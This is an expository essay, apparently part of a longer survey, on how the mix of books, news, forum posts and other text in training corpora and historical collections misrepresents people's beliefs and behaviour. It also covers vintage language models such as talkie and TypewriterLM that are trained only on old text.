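Developers now rely much less on named collections of books, because training a large model takes trillions of tokens and only the web supplies that many. Books have become a small share of the training text in open models from the past two years, although the developers of these models divide text into different categories.

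Olmo 3's pretraining mix has no separate category for published books, news or forums. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up only 0.04% of it. Marin, another open model, took 92.6% of the text in its first phase from the general web, according to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). Newspaper articles and forum arguments reach these models as unlabeled web pages.

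The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists books separately in the training data of a recent large model. They make up 0.66% of the first stage, compared with 69.91% for web pages and 16.69% for academic papers. Their share rises to 3.74% in the second stage and falls below 2% after that. Across all stages, books account for roughly 100 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the total. At the average length of a scanned Harvard volume, that would be more than 400,000 volumes, about twice the number of books in Books3.

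Books make up a larger share of the training data for some research models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) trained models of up to 2.5 billion weights on a mixture with 8.1% books, 8.8% news and 11.9% Reddit. These models are small and the mixture was made for the experiment, so its proportions don't show what commercial developers use. The text comes largely from Dolma, an open corpus whose books are from Project Gutenberg, so the books are probably mostly old enough to be out of copyright.

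None of these mixtures lists fiction separately. A share for "books" may include novels, textbooks and sermons, while much amateur fiction comes from the web. Researchers who want to know how much fiction a model was trained on have to examine the texts within each category.

In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) trained software to score about 13 million short passages from the Dolma dataset on features of storytelling. These included conflict and how far a passage presents events through a particular person's eyes. Project Gutenberg and Reddit scored high on both, and Wikipedia scored low. Pages about crime and law contained plenty of conflict but little of anyone's point of view.

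This matters for norms because a story told from inside a person's head often includes what that person feared others would think. Reddit posts may supply some of the same evidence as novels, from people who never had to interest a publisher. But the posts varied in these features even more than the corpus as a whole, so adding more Reddit wouldn't reliably add more such stories. The researchers chose passages that looked like stories, so the study can't show what share of web text is narrative. They also didn't test whether the differences affect what a model learns.

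Developers may also change the form of forum text before using it. In Olmo 3's midtraining, 5.9% of the tokens come from Reddit discussions that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Ettinger and colleagues took the discussions from academically relevant parts of the site to improve the model's scores on knowledge tests. The rewriting keeps facts that can serve as answers, but it probably removes most of the advice, apologies and reproach.

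The news in a corpus depends partly on which outlets allow crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined 3,668 news sites that an independent website had rated for political leaning and accuracy. It found that 58.0% of the neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The crawler was blocked by 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% of those rated low.

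A developer who respected these refusals would keep 42% of the neutral sites and 96% of the right-leaning ones. Fan and colleagues tested such refusals and found little change in a corpus's overall mix of topics, but counting topics wouldn't reveal a shift in political leaning. A quality filter might not correct the shift if it resembles the GPT-3 filter, which gave reliable and unreliable news similar scores. The percentages count outlets rather than articles, and they concern OpenAI's crawler, whereas Common Crawl, which supplies text for most open models, uses its own.

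### What closed developers don't disclose

Developers of open models can be very specific about their training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives a token count for every source in each phase of training and lists sources that the team considered but left out. Commercial developers rarely name their sources, as Jia and Nagaraj noted in 2025. These developers include some that let anyone download their models. Meta, for example, said it had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens but did not list their sources.

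For most commercial models, outsiders don't know what share of the training text is fiction, news or forum posts, or which books the developer included. They also don't know how often the developer repeated favored text, or what its filters treated as good writing. Reports of licensing deals provide a little information. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its content, but outsiders can't tell from the price how many of the posts Google trains on. Court records can show that a company obtained millions of books, but not how much weight those books had in any one model.

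Without these shares, nobody outside the company can calculate the selection error for a closed model's corpus. Name cloze is only a partial substitute because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a high score doesn't prove that the book itself was in the training data. The model may have learned the passages from quotations on websites.

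## Published text compared with what people believed and did

To learn whether the novels and news stories in a collection describe people accurately, researchers have to compare them with outside evidence. Some have tracked words through many decades of books to see whether changes in their use fit a society's history. Others have compared film scripts, romance novels or online posts with surveys or recordings of everyday speech. These comparisons can reveal a mismatch, but it takes more work to find out whether it comes from the choice of texts (selection error) or from a difference between what people write and what they think or do (measurement error).

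### Lanny Budd and Hitler

Google publishes tables showing how often words and short phrases appear each year in its scanned books. The 2009 version covers 5 million books and the 2012 version 8 million. Google chose books with clean scans and reliable dates from a collection that came largely from university libraries. Scholars have used the tables to trace changes in individualism, gender and urban life.

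*Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2017) argues that Google Books' word-frequency tables are a poor guide to what was popular. In principle, the collection holds one copy of each book, although reprints and new editions let some in more than once. Authors therefore influence the tables by writing a lot rather than by being widely read. The name "Frodo" appears in the fiction tables in the mid-1950s and then mostly declines, but that doesn't mean fewer people were reading *The Lord of the Rings*.

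Their best-known example is Lanny Budd, the hero of eleven novels that Upton Sinclair published between 1940 and 1953. In the 2012 fiction tables, "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War.

To find the words that changed most between two decades, the three researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of word frequencies differ. It is 0 if both decades use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. A word's contribution depends on m, its average frequency over the two decades, and on r, the lower of its two frequencies divided by m:

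contribution = m × ½[r log₂ r + (2 − r) log₂(2 − r)]

A word that is new in the later decade has r = 0 and contributes all of m. A word that doubles in frequency has r = 2/3 and contributes only about 0.08m. A new name therefore counts about twelve times as much as a word that doubled in frequency and has the same average frequency. This helps explain why the names of invented characters fill the list of the biggest changes in fiction between the 1930s and the 1940s. "Lanny" is second on that list, "Budd" is eleventh and "Hitler" is thirteenth.

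The growth of scientific publishing is a much bigger problem than a single prolific novelist. In the tables for all English books, "Figure" with a capital letter, as in the caption of a chart, overtook "figure" in the 1960s. The two biggest changes between the 1950s and the 1980s were in the use of opening and closing parentheses, and 19 of the top 30 were in mentions of the years 1968 to 1980. Academic citations would produce both patterns. Even the 2009 tables that Google labeled as fiction showed a sharp rise in "patients", "drug" and "therapy", so they evidently included medical journals. Of the four English sets that Pechenick and colleagues examined, only the 2012 fiction tables were largely free of this problem.

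This selection error changes from decade to decade, so it is easy to mistake for a change in society. In the tables for all English books, for example, masculine pronouns became less common between the 1950s and the 1980s and "women" became more common. Attitudes to women may have changed, or scientists may have changed how they wrote. The 2012 fiction tables contain little science, but "she" and "her" still became more common in them and "he" less common, so the growth of science can't fully explain the change.

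Even a better selection of books doesn't show what a change in wording means. "Must" and "shall" also became less common in fiction over those decades, while profanity and contractions became more common. People could have felt less bound by rules, or, as the contractions suggest, novelists could have been writing more as people talk.

### A reported surge in depressive language

A 2021 dispute shows how hard it is to rule out a change in the mix of books. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues asked in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* whether whole societies can become more or less depressed. Therapists use "cognitive distortion" to mean an inaccurate, overly negative way of thinking, such as "I am a loser" or "Everybody will think that I am a failure". Depressed people express more of these thoughts than others do.

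The researchers went about it as follows:

1. Therapists, linguists and native speakers chose 241 short English phrases to mark twelve types of distortion. They included "I am a", "everyone thinks" and "still feels". The team made similar lists of 435 phrases for Spanish and 296 for German.
2. The team counted each phrase in a newer version of Google's tables, which covers more than 14 million books in the three languages.
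3. They divided each year's count by the number of sentences published that year, which they estimated from punctuation marks.
4. They expressed the result in standard deviations from the phrase's own average since 1895, so that common and rare phrases could be combined.

In American books, the phrases declined for most of the 20th century and reached a low in 1978. They then rose to almost two standard deviations above any level since the 1900s. Spanish books showed a similar rise from 1984. In German books, the phrases peaked around and after each world war, stayed level from the 1950s and jumped in 2007. Of the twelve types, only "should statements" lacked the recent surge. This type is the closest to a social norm, although Bollen and colleagues think short phrases may capture it badly.

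The historian Benjamin Schmidt objected on Twitter that Google had changed which books its Ngram data included. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), a blog post by an economic historian, summarizes the argument. Google got older books by scanning library shelves and newer ones through agreements with publishers. The mix changed dramatically around 2000, and the share of fiction rose greatly. Phrases about personal experience are more common in novels than in legal treatises, so they would have become more common in the data even if novelists and lawyers had kept writing the same way. Reprints of old books also became more common, and "thou", "thy" and "thee" spiked around 2016. Google had published papers describing the two earlier versions of the data, but Schmidt could find almost no documentation for the new one (quoted in New Savanna, 2021).

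Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021) then published a letter, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*. They showed that words more typical of fiction had tended to increase more in frequency. They also found that the frequency of the marker phrases closely followed the frequency of their individual words. If "completely" and "bad" both become more common, "completely bad" usually will too, whatever is happening to people's mental health.

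In their reply, *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues argued that words such as "completely" and "bad" themselves mark distorted thinking, so one would expect them to rise together. They also pointed out that in their original paper the marker phrases had risen well above 10,000 sets of 241 random phrases, matched to the real list for length and weighted towards recent books. They calculated that the markers were about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall, but estimated that the growth of fiction would have raised the markers' frequency by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the observed rise. When they subtracted the counts in Google's fiction tables from those for all English books, the curve hardly changed.

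The random phrases are weak evidence on the disputed point. They were similar to the markers in length and age, but not in how often novelists use them. A random set includes phrases from law, science and narrative, so there is no reason to expect their frequency to rise much when novels replace other books. The markers could therefore rise more than the random phrases for the reason Schmidt and colleagues gave.

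Subtracting fiction is a better check. The 43% figure also limits how much the growth of fiction could explain. If the phrases' frequency in each kind of book had stayed the same, even a collection that turned entirely into fiction would show a rise of no more than 43%. The observed rise is hard to compare with this limit because the original charts are in standard deviations and the reply doesn't convert the rise into a percentage.

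The subtraction also depends on Google's labels, which were badly wrong in 2009, and it can't correct for changes within nonfiction. A memoir or self-help book from a commercial publisher probably contains "I am a" far more often than a monograph from a university library. If publishers supplied more memoirs and self-help books after 2000, the phrases would become more common in nonfiction even if memoirists and scholars wrote as they always had.

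Changes in the mix of books could even have produced the phrases' earlier decline, in American books before 1978. Bollen and colleagues accept that more technical writing would make the phrases rarer, and argue that this makes the recent rise more striking. But the growth in scientific writing that Pechenick and colleagues found would fit the earlier decline quite well.

The German peaks are the best evidence that events affect how often the phrases appear, since a change of suppliers around 2000 can't explain a peak in 1946. But war also disrupted publishing, which may have changed the mix of books for a few years.

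The phrases became more common in Google's tables, and both sides accept that added fiction contributed to this. The exchange did not settle whether books of the same kind had changed. Testing that would require following a single genre, preferably from the same publishers, across the period when Google's sources changed. Even a clear rise within a genre would leave a large measurement problem, because "I am a" also matches "I am a doctor". Bollen and colleagues themselves say it is uncertain whether authors' mental health reflects that of society.

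### Seven ways to choose novels

Changes in the mix of books don't distort every trend. Underwood, Kimutis and Witte, in *NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*, tested how much the choice of novels affects conclusions about literary history. They trained software to find fiction in HathiTrust, because library catalogs leave more than half of the fiction published before 1900 unlabeled. They found 210,305 volumes and made seven overlapping lists from them. One was a random sample of titles, another had equal numbers of books by men and women, and a third contained only the titles with the most library copies and editions from the first 25 years after publication.

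Underwood and colleagues used the lists to check an earlier finding that 19th-century British novelists increasingly used words of concrete physical description, such as "hard". In the original study, these words roughly doubled in frequency over the century. The increase was almost the same in the random sample, the gender-balanced list and the list of frequently reprinted books. Cleaning up the random sample, which was 8% nonfiction and 5% children's books, also made little difference. Women's share of fiction followed a similar path whether or not the researchers gave more weight to reprinted titles. It fell from a peak in the late 19th century and fully recovered only in the 21st.

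A biased sample can still show the right trend if the bias stays constant. Suppose approval of breaking off an engagement is 20 percentage points higher in novels than among the public in both 1850 and 1900. The novels would overstate approval in both years but show the correct change between them, because the errors cancel. Google's tables are less reliable for trends because their proportions of science and fiction changed. Underwood and colleagues used only fiction, which removed the largest of those changes.

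This is good evidence against dismissing every trend in books as a product of how someone selected the books. Underwood and colleagues argue that skeptics should now provide evidence. But all seven lists come from the same digital library, HathiTrust, so they may share its gaps. It has a little over half of the 19th-century fiction titles mentioned in a leading American trade magazine, and under a quarter of those from the 20th century. It covers popular and children's books less well than famous authors, and the lists leave out pulp magazines. The researchers think including children's and young-adult fiction would probably make the rise in women's share since 1970 much steeper.

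The study also notes that prominent and obscure writers can differ strikingly within a single decade. This difference cancels out when measuring change over time, but not when measuring what people approved of in a given year, such as 1894. The study also didn't test approval of anything. Novelists of every kind may have described more physical details, such as hard chairs, as the century went on while still disagreeing about social norms, such as those for engagements.

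### Film characters answer a survey

A more direct check compares the attitudes in a set of texts with a survey from the same years. *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (Chi, Jamalova and colleagues, 2026) compared 734 leading characters from 160 American films released between 1990 and 2019 with US respondents to the World Values Survey. That survey has asked representative samples about their values since 1981.

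The researchers used a language model to predict how film characters would answer survey questions. For each character, they collected the character's lines and the scene descriptions that mentioned the character, on average 180 lines and 133 descriptions. From this material, a model wrote five observations in each of three roles: psychologist, linguist and sociologist. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was then given the fifteen observations and the character's name, age and period, and predicted how the character would respond to three statements from the survey.

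Female characters rejected all three statements more firmly than male characters did, and the gap between the sexes was larger than among real Americans. The characters' answers also varied more from decade to decade, without a steady trend. The characters were not consistently more or less traditional than the public as a whole. In the table, a positive number means the characters favored men more than survey respondents did, on what the researchers describe as a five-point scale.

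| Statement | Characters' average minus respondents' |
|---|---|
| When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women | +1.57 |
| Men make better political leaders than women do | −0.77 |
| A university education is more important for a boy than for a girl | −1.21 |

These films can't be said to make Americans look simply more or less sexist than they were. A gap of 1.57 points is very large on such a scale, and the other two statements differed in the opposite direction. One would therefore want to check that the survey and the model scored the job question the same way before drawing conclusions about films.

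Screenwriters may well exaggerate the contrast between men and women. Chi and colleagues suggest that heroes express values that audiences admire and villains express those that the film condemns, so one film can contain both very egalitarian and very traditional characters. In that case the error is mainly measurement error, since the characters' opinions are not the public's and may not be the film's. The sample also has some selection error, because 484 of the characters are male and only 250 are female. This imbalance would affect an average over all the characters, but not the gap between men and women.

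Using a language model seriously complicates the findings. The researchers didn't give GPT-5-mini each character's gender and concluded that the differences emerged from behavior. But they did give it names, and a name like Jennifer is enough to infer that a character is a woman. The model may then have relied partly on general associations about what women think. This would be easy to test by giving it only the name, age and period. If the gap between men and women stayed as large, the scripts would have contributed little to it. Chi and colleagues say they haven't yet run this test. They also note that treating characters from the same film as independent probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

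Until someone runs that test, the study supports only the conclusion that a model's reading of these scripts exaggerates the differences between men and women. Nobody knows how much of the exaggeration came from the scripts themselves.

### Condoms in romance novels

Romance novels can be compared with what people do as well as what they believe. The relationship expert Susan Quilliam argued in a 2011 medical journal article that the genre harms women's sexual health. According to Talk Radio 960's *Can Romance Novels Be Hazardous To Your Health?*, one of her reasons was that condoms are mentioned in only 11.5% of the novels' romantic encounters. ABC News reported that she also cited Indiana University research that found romance novels rarely discuss condom use.

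A low rate of mentions would fit Gordon and Van Durme's findings on reporting bias. An author can leave out a condom for the same reason that authors leave out breathing, so a reader who counted only the condoms mentioned would underestimate how often the characters used them. The 11.5% is therefore not an estimate of condom use, even among the characters. To compare it with real behavior, researchers would need a survey of couples in similar situations, because many of the encounters in these novels are between new partners, who may be more likely to use condoms than long-married couples.

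If romance authors use condoms more often than their characters do, the difference is a measurement error. A perfectly representative sample of romance authors would still produce it, because the genre's conventions lead them to leave condoms out. A larger share of romance in a corpus can increase the error by giving those conventions more weight. Romance made up about a quarter of the books in BookCorpus.

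Leaving out condoms doesn't imply that authors disapprove of them. Publishers Weekly (2017) described a debate over whether romance novels should be a heightened fantasy or a model for readers' own relationships. Some authors made sure to include at least a passing reference to safe sex. "It's just one line," said the novelist Sarah Hegger. Such additions would make an older count of condom use in the genre out of date. Scholars have continued to study the subject, and *"Condoms Break. Birth Control Fails." Heroes in the Procreative Realm* (2024) cites work on it from 2000 to 2021.

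Novels may also change the behavior that researchers want to compare them with. *Love Means Never Having to be Careful* (Diekman, McDonald and Gardner, 2000) examined the relationship between reading romance novels and practicing safe sex. Its abstract reports an increased intention to use condoms, presumably after reading stories that included them. Teach Me Tonight (2010), a blog about romance fiction, cites this as evidence that novels can influence what readers think and do. People who intend to use condoms don't always use them, but if novels do change behavior, agreement between the two wouldn't prove that the novels had recorded the behavior accurately, because readers might have learned it from the novels.

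### Word associations and opinion polls

Other researchers measure associations between words instead of counting scenes or phrases. Software represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. If writers mostly use "nurse" near "she" and "her", the numbers for "nurse" will be closer to those for "woman" than to those for "man". Researchers can do this for many occupations and compare the results with census figures for the proportion of women in each one, or with people's answers in a survey.

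In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) credit Caliskan and colleagues (2017) and Garg and colleagues (2018) with pioneering checks of word associations against outside evidence. They say such checks are still rare, and object that existing ones rely on curated, historical or artificial material, such as published books or sentences written for the purpose, so a match found there may not hold for everyday writing.

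These studies usually report a correlation, so even a very close match has limited meaning. Suppose women hold 90% of the jobs in one occupation, 50% in another and 10% in a third, and a text-based measure estimates 60%, 50% and 40%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the estimated gap between the first and third occupations is 20 points instead of 80. A correlation can therefore show that texts put occupations in the right order without showing that they give the right proportions. It also can't separate selection error from measurement error, since either could shrink the gap.

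Hemmatian and colleagues compared Reddit comments on sexuality with Gallup polls on same-sex marriage. Their corpus contains 527 million posts from 2007 to 2023 about race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight and skin tone. They took about 500 comments on sexuality from each month and used three programs to score how positive or negative each one was. The yearly average scores correlated with the poll results at 0.71 over the 17 years. The comments were most negative in 2008, when 40% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage, and most positive in 2023, when 71% did.

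Two series that both rise over 17 years will correlate even if they are unrelated. Comparing year-to-year changes is a stricter test, and the correlation between those changes was −0.08. With so few years, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.55 and 0.43, so a moderate connection remains possible. But these figures don't support using the tone of Reddit comments to estimate how opinion changed in a particular year.

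The timing suggests that measurement error played a part. Support for same-sex marriage in the polls began to climb steadily in 2009, while the tone of the Reddit comments improved most between 2018 and 2023. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and younger Americans have generally been more supportive of same-sex marriage. If the users' age were the main source of error, the comments would probably have run ahead of national opinion rather than behind it.

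Tone is also a doubtful measure of approval. Someone who angrily condemns an attack on a gay couple writes a negative comment in support of gay people. The three programs also gave different results for the same sample of posts from the whole corpus, with one classifying 20% as negative, another 35% and the third 64%. Researchers can average such scores and follow them over time, but the scores can't show what percentage of users approved of anything.

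### How often people moralize

Hemmatian and colleagues trained a program to decide whether posts in the same corpus frame their content in moral terms, such as right and wrong. It classified between 49% and 74% of posts as moral, depending on the social group under discussion, with the lowest rate for posts about body weight. An earlier study they cite found moral content in only 2% to 5% of everyday communication, based on recordings of ordinary speech and on social media posts that volunteers had donated.

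Hemmatian and colleagues selected posts about groups whose treatment is publicly debated, while the earlier study included small talk and personal updates. The figures therefore do not mean that Reddit users moralize twenty times as much as other people. The same person might never mention morality in small talk but often argue about racism online. The volunteers were also willing to share their private posts with researchers, so they may differ from other people.

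The earlier researchers also looked for particular kinds of moral concern, while Hemmatian and colleagues used a single, broader category. When the labelers of the training examples were evenly split on a post, the team counted it as moral so that the program would miss fewer moral posts.

The program's mistakes could account for a good deal of the gap. In a test on 2,682 posts that people had labeled, it found 79% of the moral ones, and 73% of the posts it called moral really were. Since about half of the test posts were moral, these figures imply that it also misclassified about 28% of the others. If it made mistakes at the same rates on everyday speech of which 3% was moral, it would report about 29%:

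0.79 × 3% + 0.28 × 97% ≈ 29%

It might do better on small talk, which rarely resembles a moral argument. But even 29% is well below the lowest rate in the corpus, so mistakes of this kind are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The choice of subject probably explains much of the rest.

If someone used these posts to estimate how often people moralize in general, the choice of subject would bias the estimate. This selection error is in the topics rather than the authors, since the same people may write both the moral posts and the ordinary ones. Giving every age group and region its proper share of the corpus would therefore do little to correct it.

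The posts could still be useful evidence of injunctive norms, because people who argue about right and wrong state their standards openly, though the standards they argue about are the disputed ones. Posts classified as moral were also 19 percentage points more likely to express anger in discussions of race, and 22 points more likely in discussions of skin tone. A reader who knew a society only from such posts would learn a lot about what its members disagree on, but might greatly overestimate how much time they spend arguing.

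## Models trained on chosen eras and kinds of text

Even if novels misrepresent the people of their time, a language model trained on them might not reproduce the errors. Researchers can test this by training a model on text they choose and then questioning the model. Many of these experiments compare text from different periods, partly because historians and social scientists want models with no information about later events. Others compare different kinds of text.

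### Early experiments with dated text

In 2019 Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues introduced the Moral Choice Machine, which rates actions using software that represents each sentence as a list of numbers. Sentences with related meanings get similar lists. To rate an action such as killing people, the researchers compared the question "Should I kill people?" with two possible answers:

score = similarity to "Yes, I should" − similarity to "No, I should not"

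*The Moral Choice Machine* (2020) scored actions based on similarity to a phrase, with a positive score counting as approval. It retrained its model on news and books from various periods between 1510 and 2009, and on sources such as the Bible and national constitutions. The scores for the same actions changed with the text. This was early evidence that the choice of text affects the moral judgments researchers can draw from a model. But similarity to a phrase is only an indirect measure of approval, and there are no opinion polls from the 16th century to check it against.

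In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further pretrained two sizes of Llama 3 on historical text. They made a separate model of each size for each century from the 13th to the 21st, using only that century's text, for a total of 18 models. These models were meant to stand in for people of each century, so that the team could test ways of keeping AI systems in step with changing morals. The researchers compiled 5,104 questions, including moral dilemmas and items about worldviews, and summarized each model's answers as 19 scores.

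Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. One likely reason is that every model began as a modern one. The nine centuries of text came to 38 gigabytes, or roughly 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Meta had already trained Llama 3 on. Legal documents made up about two-thirds of the historical text by length. If they are mostly recent, some differences between the centuries would reflect a change from early printed books to court opinions.

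### Bestsellers by decade

A smaller and more uniform collection makes the comparison clearer. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, fine-tuned models on popular novels from each decade between the 1950s and the 2010s. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They collected 593 novels, mostly from the annual bestseller lists of Publishers Weekly, and grouped them by decade.
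2. They cut the novels into segments of about 8,000 tokens and turned these into exercises in which a model had to complete a passage.
3. They fine-tuned three existing models on each decade separately. The models were Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral.
4. They gave each fine-tuned model unfinished sentences and collected 50 completions of each. GPT-4 then recorded the gender, race, religion or sexual orientation of the person described. In a check of 50 cases, it was right 92% of the time.

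The sentences didn't name any group. One began "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and in another, the model had to say who cleaned the house while the speaker was at work. The table gives some results for Llama 3. Many completions didn't identify the person's group, so the percentages for men and women don't add up to 100.

| Decade of novels | Novels | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man | Woman's fiancé is also a woman | Person defacing a monument is Muslim |
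|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 64 | 8% | 60% | 2% | 22% |
| 1960s | 76 | 4% | 50% | 0% | 34% |
| 1970s | 89 | 8% | 62% | 0% | 18% |
| 1980s | 96 | 4% | 62% | 0% | 36% |
| 1990s | 97 | 12% | 36% | 6% | 26% |
| 2000s | 92 | 12% | 36% | 10% | 38% |
| 2010s | 79 | 22% | 42% | 12% | 48% |

The rise in female CEOs from 8% to 22% is from 4 to 11 completions out of 50. If the two models were equally likely to describe a woman, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. Combining decades gives stronger evidence. The CEO was a woman in 6% of completions from the four earlier models and 15% from the three later ones, a gap much less likely to arise by chance. The change is even clearer for same-sex engagements, which rose from 1 completion in 200 to 14 in 150.

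Madhusudan and colleagues link some of the changes to historical events, but these explanations are less secure. They suggest that the rise in Muslim vandals from 26% to 38% in the 2000s reflects attitudes after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although the model trained on novels from the 1980s had already reached 36%. They also find it concerning that the share of Black mathematicians fell from 28% in the 1950s model to 6% in the 2010s model. The share of White mathematicians also fell, from 20% to 10%. The later model mentioned race less often, so the decline alone is weak evidence of how novelists regarded Black mathematicians.

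### Did the novels cause the changes?

The researchers argue that the books, rather than the original models, produced most of these patterns. After fine-tuning, the three models gave similar answers to several prompts. Averaged over the decades, the nurse was a woman in 73% of completions from Gemini, 69% from Llama and 72% from Mixtral. The models had also changed in different directions to reach similar answers, with fine-tuning making Gemini mention Christianity and Islam more often and Llama less often.

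Agreement about nurses isn't very strong evidence, because all three models had probably learned the same stereotype from the web. They still differed on some prompts. Gemini made the top physics student a woman slightly more often than a man, while Llama and Mixtral more often made the student a man. The differences between decades are better evidence, because the seven models in each set had the same starting point and training procedure and differed only in the novels used.

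The models' original training may still have favored some decades. Books3, the pirated collection that several developers used, contains 59% of the novels from the 1950s and 92% of those from the 2000s. A model already trained on most of the recent novels might respond differently to further training on them. The team checked this by fine-tuning Gemini separately on books that were in Books3 and books that weren't. Both versions learned names from the novels about equally well, but the check didn't cover attitudes.

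The 1950s Llama model's answers about CEOs probably combined the novels' general picture of men and women with what Llama had already learned about modern companies. The term "CEO" didn't appear in the 1950s novels, so the model must have learned what a CEO is somewhere else. Because the term was missing, an older method that measures how closely words are associated in the books themselves gave no result for CEOs in that decade. Madhusudan and colleagues count this in favor of their own method, which lets them ask about roles that the books hardly mention.

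The choice of novels also limits the conclusions. Bestsellers are good evidence of what many people bought, but the researchers point out that these books may overrepresent mainstream views. Their method also can't separate a novelist's opinions from those of society, and they used only titles they could get in electronic form. Most of the novelists were white, Christian and heterosexual, and men outnumbered women, though less so in recent decades.

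Completing a sentence as a novelist would is also different from stating a fact or giving advice. A novelist may make the CEO a woman because readers will find that interesting, so a model trained on the novel could describe more female CEOs than the country had. The prompts concern who does what, not whether a woman should run a company, so they are closer to descriptive norms than to injunctive ones. The study shows that a fairly small set of novels can change whom a model describes in a role, even after post-training. It didn't compare the answers with employment figures or opinion polls, so it doesn't show that the model's descriptions became less accurate.

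### Building a model from old text

A Llama model fine-tuned on novels retains information about smartphones and same-sex marriage from its original training. To avoid this, some researchers train models from scratch on text published before a chosen date. These are called vintage models, a term that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) credit to the researcher Owain Evans in *Introducing talkie*. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, magazines, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It was the largest vintage model they knew of when they released it in April 2026. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright on works published by then had expired.

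The team also trained a twin of talkie on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. The two models have the same design and used the same amount of computation, so neither factor can explain a difference between their answers. Their answers could still differ because talkie's text is older, because it contains far more print and no forum posts, or because software transcribed all of it from paper. In Levine and colleagues' tests, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

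Poor transcription may be one reason talkie scored lower than its twin on general tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 removed about half the gap. The two performed similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. A strange answer from talkie to a moral question could therefore reflect the values of 1930, the kinds of documents that survive from then, or a weaker grasp of the question.

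Underwood and colleagues included both twins in their *Chronologic* test, which measured how often each model gave the highest probability to a genuine historical answer over alternatives that were wrong or out of period. When filling in missing text, talkie did so 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, the scores were 44.0% and 34.1%. Training on old text helped talkie predict old writing, partly because a model trained on the web gives lower probability to the style of a genuine answer. The test didn't measure which model was closer to what people at the time approved of.

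### Later values in old text

A vintage model can accidentally learn about later events if, for example, a modern editor added an introduction to an old book or a catalog gives the wrong date. Talkie learned something about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its text was supposed to end in 1930. A passage about the United Nations may also contain postwar ideas about race, war or the rights of women.

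Luo, Shinnick and colleagues warn in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) that later social values are harder to detect than later facts. A researcher can test for later facts by asking the model who was president in 1936, but there may be no date before which nobody held a particular opinion. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and a corpus of 54 billion tokens that is meant to end in 1913. An early version nevertheless generated text saying that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. The team identified the journal of the US House of Representatives as the likely source. The catalog dated the whole series by its first year, 1789, so the filter let in volumes from the 1960s and later.

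Questions for vintage models also need unusually careful wording. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a modern test of everyday reasoning in the style of an earlier period, for example by changing "baking cookies" to baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A modern survey question may therefore measure how well a vintage model understands the wording.

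### Modern feedback and etiquette manuals

Post-training creates another difficulty. The talkie team wanted a chatbot that hadn't learned from modern conversations, so they began by fine-tuning the model on questions and answers made from old reference works, including cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and etiquette manuals.

An etiquette manual is useful historical evidence because it states injunctive norms directly, but its author may have been describing how the middle class wished to behave. Emphasizing such books in post-training could make talkie's norms more proper than those in the newspapers and novels it was pretrained on. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie followed instructions but did not report how post-training changed its moral judgments.

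The team then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's responses, and trained talkie to produce responses that Sonnet rated higher. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of fine-tuning used conversations between talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6. The team accepts that this feedback inevitably made talkie's behavior less true to its period. After going through the process, an earlier, smaller version answered in numbered lists like a web article.

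Modern feedback may change the attitude in an answer as well as its form. A judge that gives high scores to clear and helpful answers might also favor polite ones, and so discourage insults that were common in print in 1930. This would make the chatbot's views look more modern than those in its corpus. Researchers could check for this by asking the base model and the chatbot the same questions, in a form both can answer.

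To keep modern influence out of the fine-tuning answers, the TypewriterLM team accepted an answer only if nearly all its words, apart from common function words such as "the" and "this", appeared in one old source document. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers. The team then trained TypewriterLM to write questions for a larger set and kept 287,860 question-answer pairs that a modern model judged coherent. Modern models still influenced what counted as a good exchange, but most of the wording in the answers came from the period.

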